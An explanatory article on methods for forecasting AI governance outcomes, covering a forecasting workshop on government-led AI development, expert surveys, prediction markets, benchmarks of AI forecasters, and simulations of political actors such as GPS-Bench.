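Extremising pushes the average forecast away from 50% by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than one. Forecasters do this because different people may hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at about 84%, but every kind of average gives 70%. If both forecasters had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Organisers normally estimate the right factor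 from a group's past results, but few groups have a long enough record on AI governance for this.

Extremising can also push a governance forecast in the wrong direction, because it moves forecasts away from 50% and the base rate for most treaties and bills is far below that. If the base rate is 20% and two people each reach 35% from independent clues, someone with both clues should forecast about 54%. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 would instead lower the forecast from 35% to 28%. Pushing the forecast away from the base rate would be better.

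### A workshop on government-led AI

IAPS used the IDEA protocol to forecast whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which it called AIR-10. In principle, a trial could identify such a system by having judges compare ten weeks of work by research teams without modern AI with one week of work by teams using the system, without knowing which teams had used it. A project would count as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. A law requiring a company to hand over a copy afterwards would not be enough.

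The organisers also asked participants to assume that someone in the United States develops the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. This let people with very different views about the pace of AI answer the same question, but it also makes the result a conditional forecast rather than an overall probability.

The condition did not specify when before 2035 the system would arrive. Four participants argued that if it arrived within several years, the government would be too slow to lead the project. Separate forecasts for early and late arrival would have shown how much of the group's disagreement was about timing.

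Eleven of the 26 people invited took part in the three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. After brief training on probabilities, they wrote private forecasts and gave their reasons. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, studied data on past technologies, discussed their differences with a facilitator from RAND, and made their final forecasts.

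The data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping reference classes.

| Reference class | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

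The plain average of these shares is 52%. Participants also had a tool that used a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, and then predicted the result for AIR-10. With all five classes weighted equally, the tool gave a 59% chance of government leadership, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The data include only technologies that somebody built, which suits this question because it is about who builds AIR-10, given that somebody does. In most base rates, leaving out the failures would be a serious flaw.

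The group's mean forecast was 34%, compared with the tool's 59%. Participants also divided that probability among five forms a government-led project could take, defined so that exactly one would apply.

| Form | Mean forecast | A consideration participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government may not want to pick a winner |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies may want the funding and legal protection |
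| Government laboratory | 4% | These laboratories lag far behind in talent and computing power |
| Company nationalised midway | 4% | The historical data contain no example |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | Companies are already trying to build such systems |

Listing the forms also made it possible to check each person's arithmetic. The five numbers added up exactly to the overall forecast for seven of the 11 participants, were off by one percentage point for three, and were off by eight points for one.

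The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. There is no strong reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that were asked in a 2022 tournament and had resolved by mid-2025.

Participants also gave a 90% interval, defined as the range in which the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed superforecaster would probably fall. The average interval, 11% to 61%, describes how unsure a typical participant was. It is not a margin of error for the 34%, because averaging the ends of 11 intervals doesn't produce an interval for the group.

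Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if one succeeded. The historical classes suggested 77%, but IAPS calculated that figure only after the workshop. Participants might well have given a higher estimate if they had seen it, since most raised their main forecast after seeing the other historical data.

### What an R² of 0.9 means

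*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* concludes that the workshop had little effect on its participants. Its main evidence is that a linear fit on their first forecasts accounts for 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). IAPS takes this, together with the wide intervals, as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve.

R² is a poor measure of whether people changed their minds, though, because it shows whether they kept their positions relative to one another. If all 11 participants had raised their forecasts by ten points, R² would have been 1 despite the large change. With only 11 people, one or two unusually high or low forecasts can also account for much of the correlation. Eight participants did raise their main forecast because of the historical data, but IAPS found that the revisions were fairly small on average, which is better evidence for its conclusion.

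The discussion may have been useful even though the revisions were small. Policy experts may already have been thinking of the Manhattan Project when they wrote their first answers, and three hours is little time to change a considered view. Nobody yet knows whether the final forecasts are more accurate than the first ones, and no comparison group skipped the discussion. IAPS can't fully separate the effect of the historical data from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts, because its records combine the two.

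The participants' average interval was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end, so discussion didn't give them false confidence. But there is little case for extremising their 34% forecast, which a factor of 1.5 would lower to 27%, because they had all seen the same data and heard the same arguments.

### An opinion survey is not a forecast

The workshop's question may never resolve, because AIR-10 might not be built in the United States by 2035, but it at least defines what would count. Many expert surveys about AI governance lack such definitions. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. Respondents used a slider to rate how coherent they expected AI governance to be in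 2035. The scale ran from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement, which scored 100. The mean answer was 32.

The 32% figure is a rating, not the probability of an event. In 2035, one observer might rate the world at 20 and another at 45, and no document would show which was right, so nobody could give any of the respondents a Brier score.

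CFR also asked what a binding international treaty would do, though the answers don't measure how likely one is. More than 70% of respondents said it would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition if coherence means common rules with enforcement. More interestingly, 43% expected a treaty to concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that they may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited the number of nuclear powers. A forecaster could turn the second result into a conditional question by specifying the treaty's terms, a date, and a way of counting the organisations able to train frontier models.

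Short summaries of a survey can blur this distinction. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". The full results show only that more than 70% think an accident would push governance towards coherence if one happened. A planner relying on the summary could overestimate the chance of an agreement after an accident.

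The survey also shows how an average can hide disagreement. When CFR asked whether frontier AI would be concentrated or widespread in 2035, 46% of respondents chose the concentrated half of the scale and 54% chose the widespread half. Only 10% gave an answer between 40 and 60, so a mean near the middle would represent few respondents. The split also depends on who answered. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The older group made up 41% of the respondents who gave their age. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America.

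Surveys like this are still useful at an earlier stage, for identifying which conditions experts think matter and where they disagree enough to justify a proper forecasting question.

### Markets and public platforms

On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. Metaculus collects forecasts without requiring anyone to bet money and publishes a combined figure. Both kinds of forecast are public, free to consult and continuously updated.

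Forecasting platforms work best on regulatory questions with a near deadline. For example, one question in this summer's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the development of data centres. Forecasts on larger questions are harder to interpret. In 2025 Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop the first transformative AI, far below the IAPS workshop's 34%. IAPS's definition of a government-led project is unusually strict, which should have made its figure lower. But the two questions also used different thresholds for AI, and only IAPS assumed development in the United States by 2035, so the gap doesn't show that either group was wrong. Platform forecasts also change, so anyone planning around the 13% would need the current figure.

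Thin trading is a common problem in prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that someone who finds a mispriced market can often invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. That leaves little financial reward for studying an obscure AI bill. When a market has few traders, its price may also reflect just one person's opinion. A planner can check how much money has changed hands before relying on the price.

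Wording matters even more when money is at stake. Suppose a contract on whether the United States would "regulate frontier AI" in 2026 had traded at 40 cents after the White House accord. That price could have reflected a 40% chance of a new law, or traders could have been certain that no law would pass but seen a 40% chance that the exchange would count the voluntary accord.

Long horizons also distort market prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the United States and China sign a treaty within three years, and every trader thinks the chance is 6%. Their money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, or about 12.5% over the period. They expect a "no" contract to pay 94 cents on average, so they would buy it only below about 84 cents, when "yes" costs more than about 16 cents. They would buy "yes" only below about 5 cents. The "yes" price could therefore sit anywhere between 5 and 16 cents, and no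 trader would have a reason to correct it. Paying interest on traders' stakes reduces the problem.

Conditional markets, which would be more useful to policymakers, are rarer still. The exchange has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, so traders may tie up their money for years and get only their stake back. Most governance questions have no market at all. Metaculus recently introduced Autocast, an AI tool that will forecast almost any question a user types (Hanania, *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*). Whether such tools can fill the gap depends on their accuracy.

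### How accurate are AI forecasters?

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and compare several analyses. Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's forecaster on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since they could all have relied on the same facts.

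Metaculus compares teams of bots with its professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
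| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best individual people are still ahead, because four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The summer figure is for a team of the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors that most of them share.

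ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar trend. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, since it means only that a gap as large as the one observed would be common if the system and superforecasters were equally good.

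The comparison with superforecasters relies on statistical extrapolation because they last answered questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems are therefore being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new human round for this autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons, which matters for governance because a treaty can take years to ratify.

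The third objection is that entrants could do very well on questions taken from prediction platforms by copying the current market price, which they are given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entrants, found that 442 did worse than this price and that none reliably beat it. Copying is of little use when no market exists, as might be the case for a question about Chinese import approvals.

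AI systems have also started to win open tournaments. In July forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 5 September one did, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Preseen's system, for example, came third in the spring but missed the top five in the summer. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

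The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen describes its agent reading Amharic election results from PDFs and following Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A similar system could track every ratification notice, committee calendar and licensing rule that bears on AI, but it would have no special insight into private conversations between Trump and Xi. Governments and companies are already buying such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios of regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

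### Contradictory answers

An AI system may give inconsistent probabilities when asked several related questions. Asked separately, it might give an 8% chance that the United States and China sign a treaty by 2029 and a 10% chance that such a treaty is in force by then, even though a treaty has to be signed before it can take effect. Such errors are a serious problem for forecasts built from stages or branches.

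*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for contradictory forecasts. For each question, a language model writes related ones, including the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, and a chain in which each event implies the next. A forecasting system answers them all and records its reasoning. A second, smaller model then reads all the answers and reasoning together and revises the probabilities. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the method reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score of a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 9.3%.

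The method seems to work because of the written reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set eliminated every contradiction but improved accuracy by only 2.8%. A human group whose branch probabilities don't add up can likewise revisit its reasons instead of rescaling the numbers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a rule for combining human and AI decisions. A person and an AI system decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. On six datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. The benefit shrinks when people and AI systems make the same mistakes. The rule gives a yes or no answer,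 so a governance forecaster who needs a probability could borrow only the general idea of bringing in another person when the human and AI forecasts are far apart.

### Conditional questions

Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as the chance of a US–China agreement if a severe AI incident happens first. According to a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. They are working on a new benchmark and expect results within a few months.

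Until then, a forecaster who uses AI to fill in a table of branches should check that the answers are consistent. She can ask for the probability of each branch, the forecast within each branch and the overall forecast in separate sessions. If the branches combine to 6% and the direct answer is 12%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The check takes very little effort, though agreement would not show that the numbers are right.

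Forecasts of a policy's effect are harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare that with an AI system's forecast. They hope the gap in accuracy between forecasting events and forecasting the effects of decisions is similar in the game and in real politics, but this is far from certain.

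AI progress is particularly hard to use as a condition in forecasts. Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, according to Astral Codex Ten, so they may give too low a probability to scenarios in which AI advances quickly. Telling an AI system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't solve this. The institute's researchers said that a system given this instruction raises its estimates on all AI-related questions without working out what fast progress would imply. It might therefore raise its estimate of the chance of a US–China agreement merely because the agreement is about AI, when fast progress could just as well make both governments less willing to stop.

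## Simulating the actors

In a negotiation, each party's choice depends on what the others do. Beijing's import licensing, for example, held up H200 chips that Washington had already agreed to sell. Forecasters who use base rates or pooled judgements treat an agreement as an event that either happens or doesn't, without modelling how the parties respond to each other.

Simulation is meant to account for how parties react to one another. The forecaster assigns each party's aims and options to a person, an equation or an AI model, and then has them interact. Simulation could also help governments. *Role Playing*, a review of the method, gives the example of Argentina's generals, who failed to predict how Britain would respond when they occupied the Falkland Islands.

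### People playing the parties

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict how it ends. According to *Role Play Works*, his participants read about real conflicts and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some used their judgement, while others acted out the parties' roles with one another, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

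Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports results for eight conflicts. Role-players were right in 62% of their forecasts, students using unaided judgement in 32%, and game theorists in 31%. In an earlier study of five conflicts, game theorists scored 28%, which Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, calls no better than chance. Armstrong also thinks the earlier study's design favoured the game theorists.

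Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method called structured analogies, in which forecasters list similar past conflicts and use their outcomes to predict the new one. Forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time. Expertise did not seem to improve accuracy, although the experts Green asked had expected it to. In *Role Thinking*, a later study of nine conflicts by Green and Armstrong (2011), novices in role-playing groups were right 60% of the time. Green and Armstrong recommend such groups over asking one person to imagine being in each party's position.

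Doubling the hit rate is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is narrow. Green and Armstrong, who both advocate the method, produced most of it. The 105 role-play forecasts in the 2004 study cover only eight conflicts, so another eight could give quite a different figure. Participants also chose from a prepared list of outcomes. Someone forecasting the Manchester pact would have to write the list herself, and might leave out what actually happens.

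A role-play produces one decision, so a forecaster needs to run it with several groups to get a probability. If three of ten groups playing the G20 leaders adopt a pact, her starting estimate is 30%. She should compare that with a base rate, because students playing the leaders may find it easier to agree than the leaders themselves do.

### Tabletop exercises

Officials use a similar method, the tabletop exercise, in which players take the parts of governments or companies and respond to a scripted crisis. *Role Playing* describes an early example in which senior American officers simulated the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, and that any bombing would be worse overall than none. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. This single success doesn't show how often such exercises are wrong.

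An exercise about a future AI crisis is harder to check than Green's experiments because the crisis is invented. If players representing the United States and China agree to shut down a dangerous system, there is no real decision to compare with theirs. The result also depends heavily on the script, as it did in the 2024 wargames on human-level AI.

Exercises can still help with conditional forecasts. The earlier worked example used an invented 15% chance of a US–China agreement after a severe AI incident. Running the same incident with ten separate groups would at least give the forecaster results to compare with that figure, and the players might think of obstacles she had missed. The exercises wouldn't measure how likely the incident is.

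### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, uses equations instead of players. Experts place each party's position on the disputed issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then estimate the party's influence and the issue's salience, meaning how high a priority it is for that party. The table shows an example for the Manchester pact with invented numbers, where 0 is a statement of principles and 100 is a binding treaty with inspections.

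| Party | Position | Influence | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| China | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| European Union | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Britain | 70 | 40 | 90 |

The simplest prediction is the average position, weighted by influence times salience:

Σ(influence × salience × position) / Σ(influence × salience)

This gives about 36, which represents a pact with some commitments but no inspections. But the average doesn't account for vetoes. If the United States can block the pact and won't accept anything above 15, a pact at 36 won't be agreed.

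The model goes further by asking whether each party would gain from pressuring each of the others. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, sets out the calculation in his original version. If party A challenges party B, A's expected payoff is

S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

where S is B's salience on a scale from 0 to 1, P is A's chance of prevailing if B resists, and U is how much A values each result. Suppose Britain challenges the United States, has a 30% chance of prevailing, and values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. The challenge is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.58. Most of that comes from the 0.4, which is the chance that Washington gives in because it has other priorities. Anyone who finds this implausible has found a good reason to question the model's output. The model compares the payoff with that of leaving the other party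 alone, and repeats the comparison for every pair.

His newer version adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly a party prefers holding its position to reaching a deal. Each party starts unsure whether the others would rather coerce or compromise, and whether they would fight back under pressure. It revises these beliefs after each round. The simulation stops when another round would leave the parties worse off on average.

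The model's reputation rests on a claim of 90% accuracy. Stanley Feder, a former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Science News that he had used it well over a thousand times and found it more than 90% accurate. In an article published by the Hoover Institution, he said the CIA's tests used forecasts made before the events, so the model could not simply have been fitted to known results.

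The meaning of "accurate" is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Green pointed out that in Feder's 1995 evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model and the analysts both got the direction of the outcome right, but that the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases and the analysts in only half as many. He adds that when the two disagreed, the model was right. If Feder's figures are correct, this is a good answer to Green, but it lowers the claimed accuracy from 90% to 60%.

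Bueno de Mesquita also tested both versions on European Union decisions. On nine issues for which he had all four inputs, the new model missed the outcome by 8.9 points on average, compared with 21.5 for the old model and 11.8 for the weighted average of the starting positions. When he replaced the experts' estimates of resolve with 50 for every party, the new model's average error rose to about 22. A few large misses account for much of that error. Under one of his two measures of influence, the model's median error was still lower than the weighted average's, at 10.1 points against 12.5. He also reports that the new model beat the weighted average on 37 other issues for which he had no estimates of resolve. The political scientist Christopher Achen had already found that the weighted average did at least as well as more complex models on a larger set of EU decisions.

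Bueno de Mesquita designed the model for bargaining in which a party might use coercion, and expects it to do worse where the same parties cooperate year after year, as EU governments do. On that view, it should predict US–Chinese bargaining over chips better than EU legislation on AI. A forecaster can calculate the weighted average in a few minutes, and should trust a more complex model only if it has beaten that average on similar disputes.

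### What GPS-Bench contains

AI models can now play the parties as well, and their conversations are often convincing, but they may not be correct. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people, and 15 of those studies checked only whether the results were plausible. Their own project, GPS-Bench, published in September 2026, compares simulated politics with the public record.

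The collection holds 1,233 AI governance instruments (laws, bills, regulations and official guidelines). For each one, the researchers try to reconstruct what an observer could have known beforehand. They collect dated events that preceded the instrument, called antecedents, and build profiles of the actors from votes, company filings, lobbying disclosures and trade data. Instruments from before 2024 can serve as examples or training material, and those from 2024 onwards are for testing.

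The simulator has to predict three things about each measure:

- **Passage:** whether it is adopted or fails.
- **Relevance:** which of 34 types of actor, such as chipmakers, regulators or courts, it materially affects.
- **Impact:** whether each affected actor gains or loses.

People coded the actors, actions and impacts in 679 cases from cited evidence. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers use for training and keep out of the main tests.

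The collection suits forecasts of American law better than forecasts of treaties. *gps bench ai bills* (2026), the dataset's public description, lists 984 instruments as of August, of which 838 were American and only one was multilateral. It describes the American state measures as close to a census of enacted AI laws but a thin sample of bills that were only introduced. Many Chinese documents carry the date of their English translation, so a policy from 2022 can appear to be from 2025 and end up on the wrong side of the split.

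### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for passage because failure is so common. Of the 558 AI bills in Congress counted earlier, 14 became law, so someone who always predicts failure would be right 97.5% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of adopted measures predicted correctly + share of failed measures predicted correctly)

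A forecaster who always predicts "fail" gets 0% of the adopted bills right and 100% of the failed ones, for a score of 0.5. A perfect forecaster scores 1.

The impact scores use macro-F1. For one answer, such as "gains", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of actors correctly labelled as gaining, FP the number wrongly labelled as gaining, and FN the number of gainers that the forecaster missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "gains" and "loses". Suppose eight actors gain from a law and two lose. A forecaster who says that all ten gain is right 80% of the time, but her F1 is 0.89 for gains and 0 for losses, so her macro-F1 is only 0.44.

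Both measures score yes-or-no answers, unlike the Brier score, which scores probabilities. If a bill passes, a model that gave it a 51% chance gets the same credit as one that gave it a 99% chance.

### What past events add

Le and colleagues tested whether a model predicts better when it is given the events that led up to a measure. Adding those events raised its balanced accuracy in predicting passage from 0.80, with only the bill, to 0.89.

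A statistical rule that used only the jurisdiction reached 0.86, so the gain is smaller than it looks. The rule probably did well because of the mix of cases. In the August version of the dataset, 220 federal bills had died when their Congress ended, while none of the 44 Chinese instruments counted as failed. A forecaster could do well by predicting failure for bills in Congress and adoption almost everywhere else. Forecasts based on the bill's text alone did worse than the jurisdiction rule, and those that also used past events beat it by only 0.03.

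The antecedents made predictions of impact slightly worse. The researchers had usable events for 17 test bills and tried three models on them, with one call covering all the actors.

| Model | Macro-F1, bill only | With past events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They repeated the comparison with each actor simulated separately, both with and without access to the others' answers. The score fell in seven of the nine comparisons overall, stayed the same in one and rose by 0.01 in the other.

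The researchers think this is because whether a measure passes depends on timing and political pressure, which a model can infer from past events, while its impact depends on how the measure works. For example, the Megaspeed scandal made Washington more likely to adopt the recent controls on remote access to AI chips, but cloud companies lose the same Chinese customers under those controls whether or not there was a scandal. Details about the scandal may only make it harder for a model to predict who would lose money.

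This explanation is sensible, but 17 bills are too few to establish it. The nine comparisons also reuse the same bills, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate experiments. Small differences may be noise, since a fifth of the predictions changed when the researchers ran identical requests twice on their smallest test.

### One model or many agents

GPS-Bench found that a single model that reads the bill and answers for everyone predicted impact better than a simulation with separate agents, even though separate agents ought to predict reactions better.

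| Method | Macro-F1 on impact |
|---|---|
| One model answers for all actors together | 0.77 |
| Separate agents answer alone | 0.65 |
| Agents see the other answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Agents exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |

Le and colleagues think the single model does better because gains and losses are relative. A rule that restricts large platforms may help their competitors and the regulators who enforce it, and this is easier to identify when all of them are considered together. An agent that considers only its own interests also tends to label every law as relevant to it, but a typical measure affected only about five of the 34 types of actor. The single model's F1 score on relevance was 0.39, compared with 0.28 for separate agents.

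The 0.77 overstates how well the single model would do in practice, too. In the impact test, the researchers told the models which actors a measure affected and asked only whether each gained or lost. An analyst would first have to identify those actors, and the same approach scored 0.39 on that task.

It is unclear whether agents predict better when they talk to each other. Three rounds of messages raised their score from 0.65 to 0.70. But in another test, on 20 bills, agents that answered alone scored 0.735, and no form of discussion improved on that. Adversarial debate left the score almost unchanged, while attempts to persuade or recruit particular actors lowered it to 0.65. In Green's experiments, by contrast, people who interacted did much better than people who didn't. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and his results are no reason to expect the same benefit from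 AI agents.

Detailed descriptions of the actors were unreliable as well. Telling each agent what its actor wants and fears raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.64 to 0.70 but cut DeepSeek's from 0.61 to 0.45. Examples of how actors had fared under earlier measures worked better, and brought DeepSeek to 0.72 even with the detailed descriptions. Further training on past cases also raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.604 to 0.716 on a separate set of human-labelled cases. Someone simulating the Commerce Department should therefore collect its past decisions before describing its motives.

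The models were worst at predicting what actors would do. The 15 possible actions included lobbying, suing and complying, and the best result was an F1 of 0.25, pooled across all actions. Always answering "comply" scored 0.12. This is a serious weakness, because people simulate negotiations mainly to find out how the parties will react.

### The 2022 chip controls

The most detailed simulation concerns the American chip controls of 7 October 2022. Ten agents represented actors including the US executive, Congress, American chipmakers, the Chinese government and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Each agent first produced a position on its own. The two American political agents supported expanding the controls. Most of the commercial agents, both American and Chinese, supported adjusting them, usually by loosening the thresholds. The Chinese government agent's position was to keep the controls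 because they justified a push for self-reliance.

The agents then spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. They made 270 attempts, and none changed a position. In a version with 13 agents, one of 370 attempts succeeded with DeepSeek and 13 of 390 with Qwen.

Le and colleagues conclude that material interests limit persuasion, but their set-up would produce much the same result whether or not that is true. Under the standard instruction in GPS-Bench, an agent must reason only from its own interests, and nothing during the ten rounds changes those interests. The positions are also broad, so an agent could make a real concession and still count as wanting to "expand". Actual American policy has been much less stable. The government tightened the controls in 2023 and loosened some of them in 2025 and 2026, after a change of president and during trade talks that the simulation doesn't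 include.

When the researchers let the 13 agents make deals, they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. Their terms included a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and a truce that traded market access for an end to retaliation. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. Forecasters can't treat either number as the probability of a US–China deal, but the terms could suggest useful questions.

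One exchange also suggests that the agents may have known about events after the date being simulated. Acting alone, the agent for the US executive proposed lowering the thresholds to catch Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Nvidia designed those chips to comply with the October 2022 rule, so nobody could have named them when the rule was issued. The US government restricted them a year later. The models' training data ran to about 2024, so the agent may simply have repeated what happened. After a pitch from the chipmakers' agent, it settled on a looser policy, further from the real decision.

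The simulation did better on a smaller case, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power. The agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner without seeing the other's proposal. Nvidia did contribute $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the government. The simulation was therefore right that both companies would take part, but wrong that they would do so as partners.

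### How much of the passage score is real

The 0.89 for passage is probably higher than the method would score on new bills. The models saw each bill's title and a summary from which the researchers had removed phrases such as "signed into law", but Le and colleagues say that the summaries still leaked the outcome for most American bills. When they used titles alone on 329 American bills, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since a title contains less information than a summary and a purely American sample removes most of the help the models got from knowing a bill's jurisdiction. These results don't show how far the 0.80 and the 0.89 would fall if the summaries didn't leak the outcome.

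The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 as their main model because its training data ended in September 2021 and so should have contained nothing about measures from 2024 onwards. Yet when they asked it directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it got four right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, got all six right. They also tested a version for predicting passage in which the model received a summary of the agents' discussion. It scored 0.96, but they consider that score contaminated and present it only as an upper limit.

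A clean test would use only measures that are newer than the model's training data and have already passed or failed. Adopted measures are easy to find, but most bills don't officially fail until the legislature adjourns. The researchers found only three failures that qualified: a state bill that a governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. Three cases are far too few to estimate the model's accuracy on failures, which makes up half of balanced accuracy.

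The search for clean cases also revealed a bias in the antecedents. At one stage the researchers required every bill to have documented past events, which removed the only recent failed bill from their American data because nobody had published an analysis of it. Bills that attract enough attention to have a written history may be more likely to pass, so the existence of that history could itself help a model predict the outcome.

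Le and colleagues have stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures and plan to score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This will be a better test because the outcomes don't exist yet, so they can't have leaked into the predictions. But at the 2.5% base rate for AI bills, only about two of the 68 would become law, and getting one of those right or wrong would change balanced accuracy by about 0.25.

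### Past events are not branches

The antecedents in GPS-Bench had already happened when each measure appeared, so giving them to a model describes the present, like the briefing on the Shenzhen summit in the earlier section. The rise from 0.80 to 0.89 is therefore no evidence that branching over possible futures makes forecasts more accurate.

Le and colleagues did something closer to branching with an earlier version of their system. Agents representing politicians, voters and companies reacted to a proposed measure, and another agent turned their reactions into a probability of adoption. The researchers tested the system on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names. It was right 77% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.11, but many of the decisions were well known, so the model may have recognised some of them. The researchers then varied the state of the world for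 two hypothetical measures, a licence for training frontier models and a duty to report large training runs.

| Assumed condition | Licence adopted | Reporting adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor political issue | 8% | 18% |
| An AI attack on the power grid has just happened | 82% | 82% |
| Unemployment is high and voters blame AI | 72% | 72% |
| The economy is shrinking | 8% | 72% |
| An election is near | 18% | 62% |

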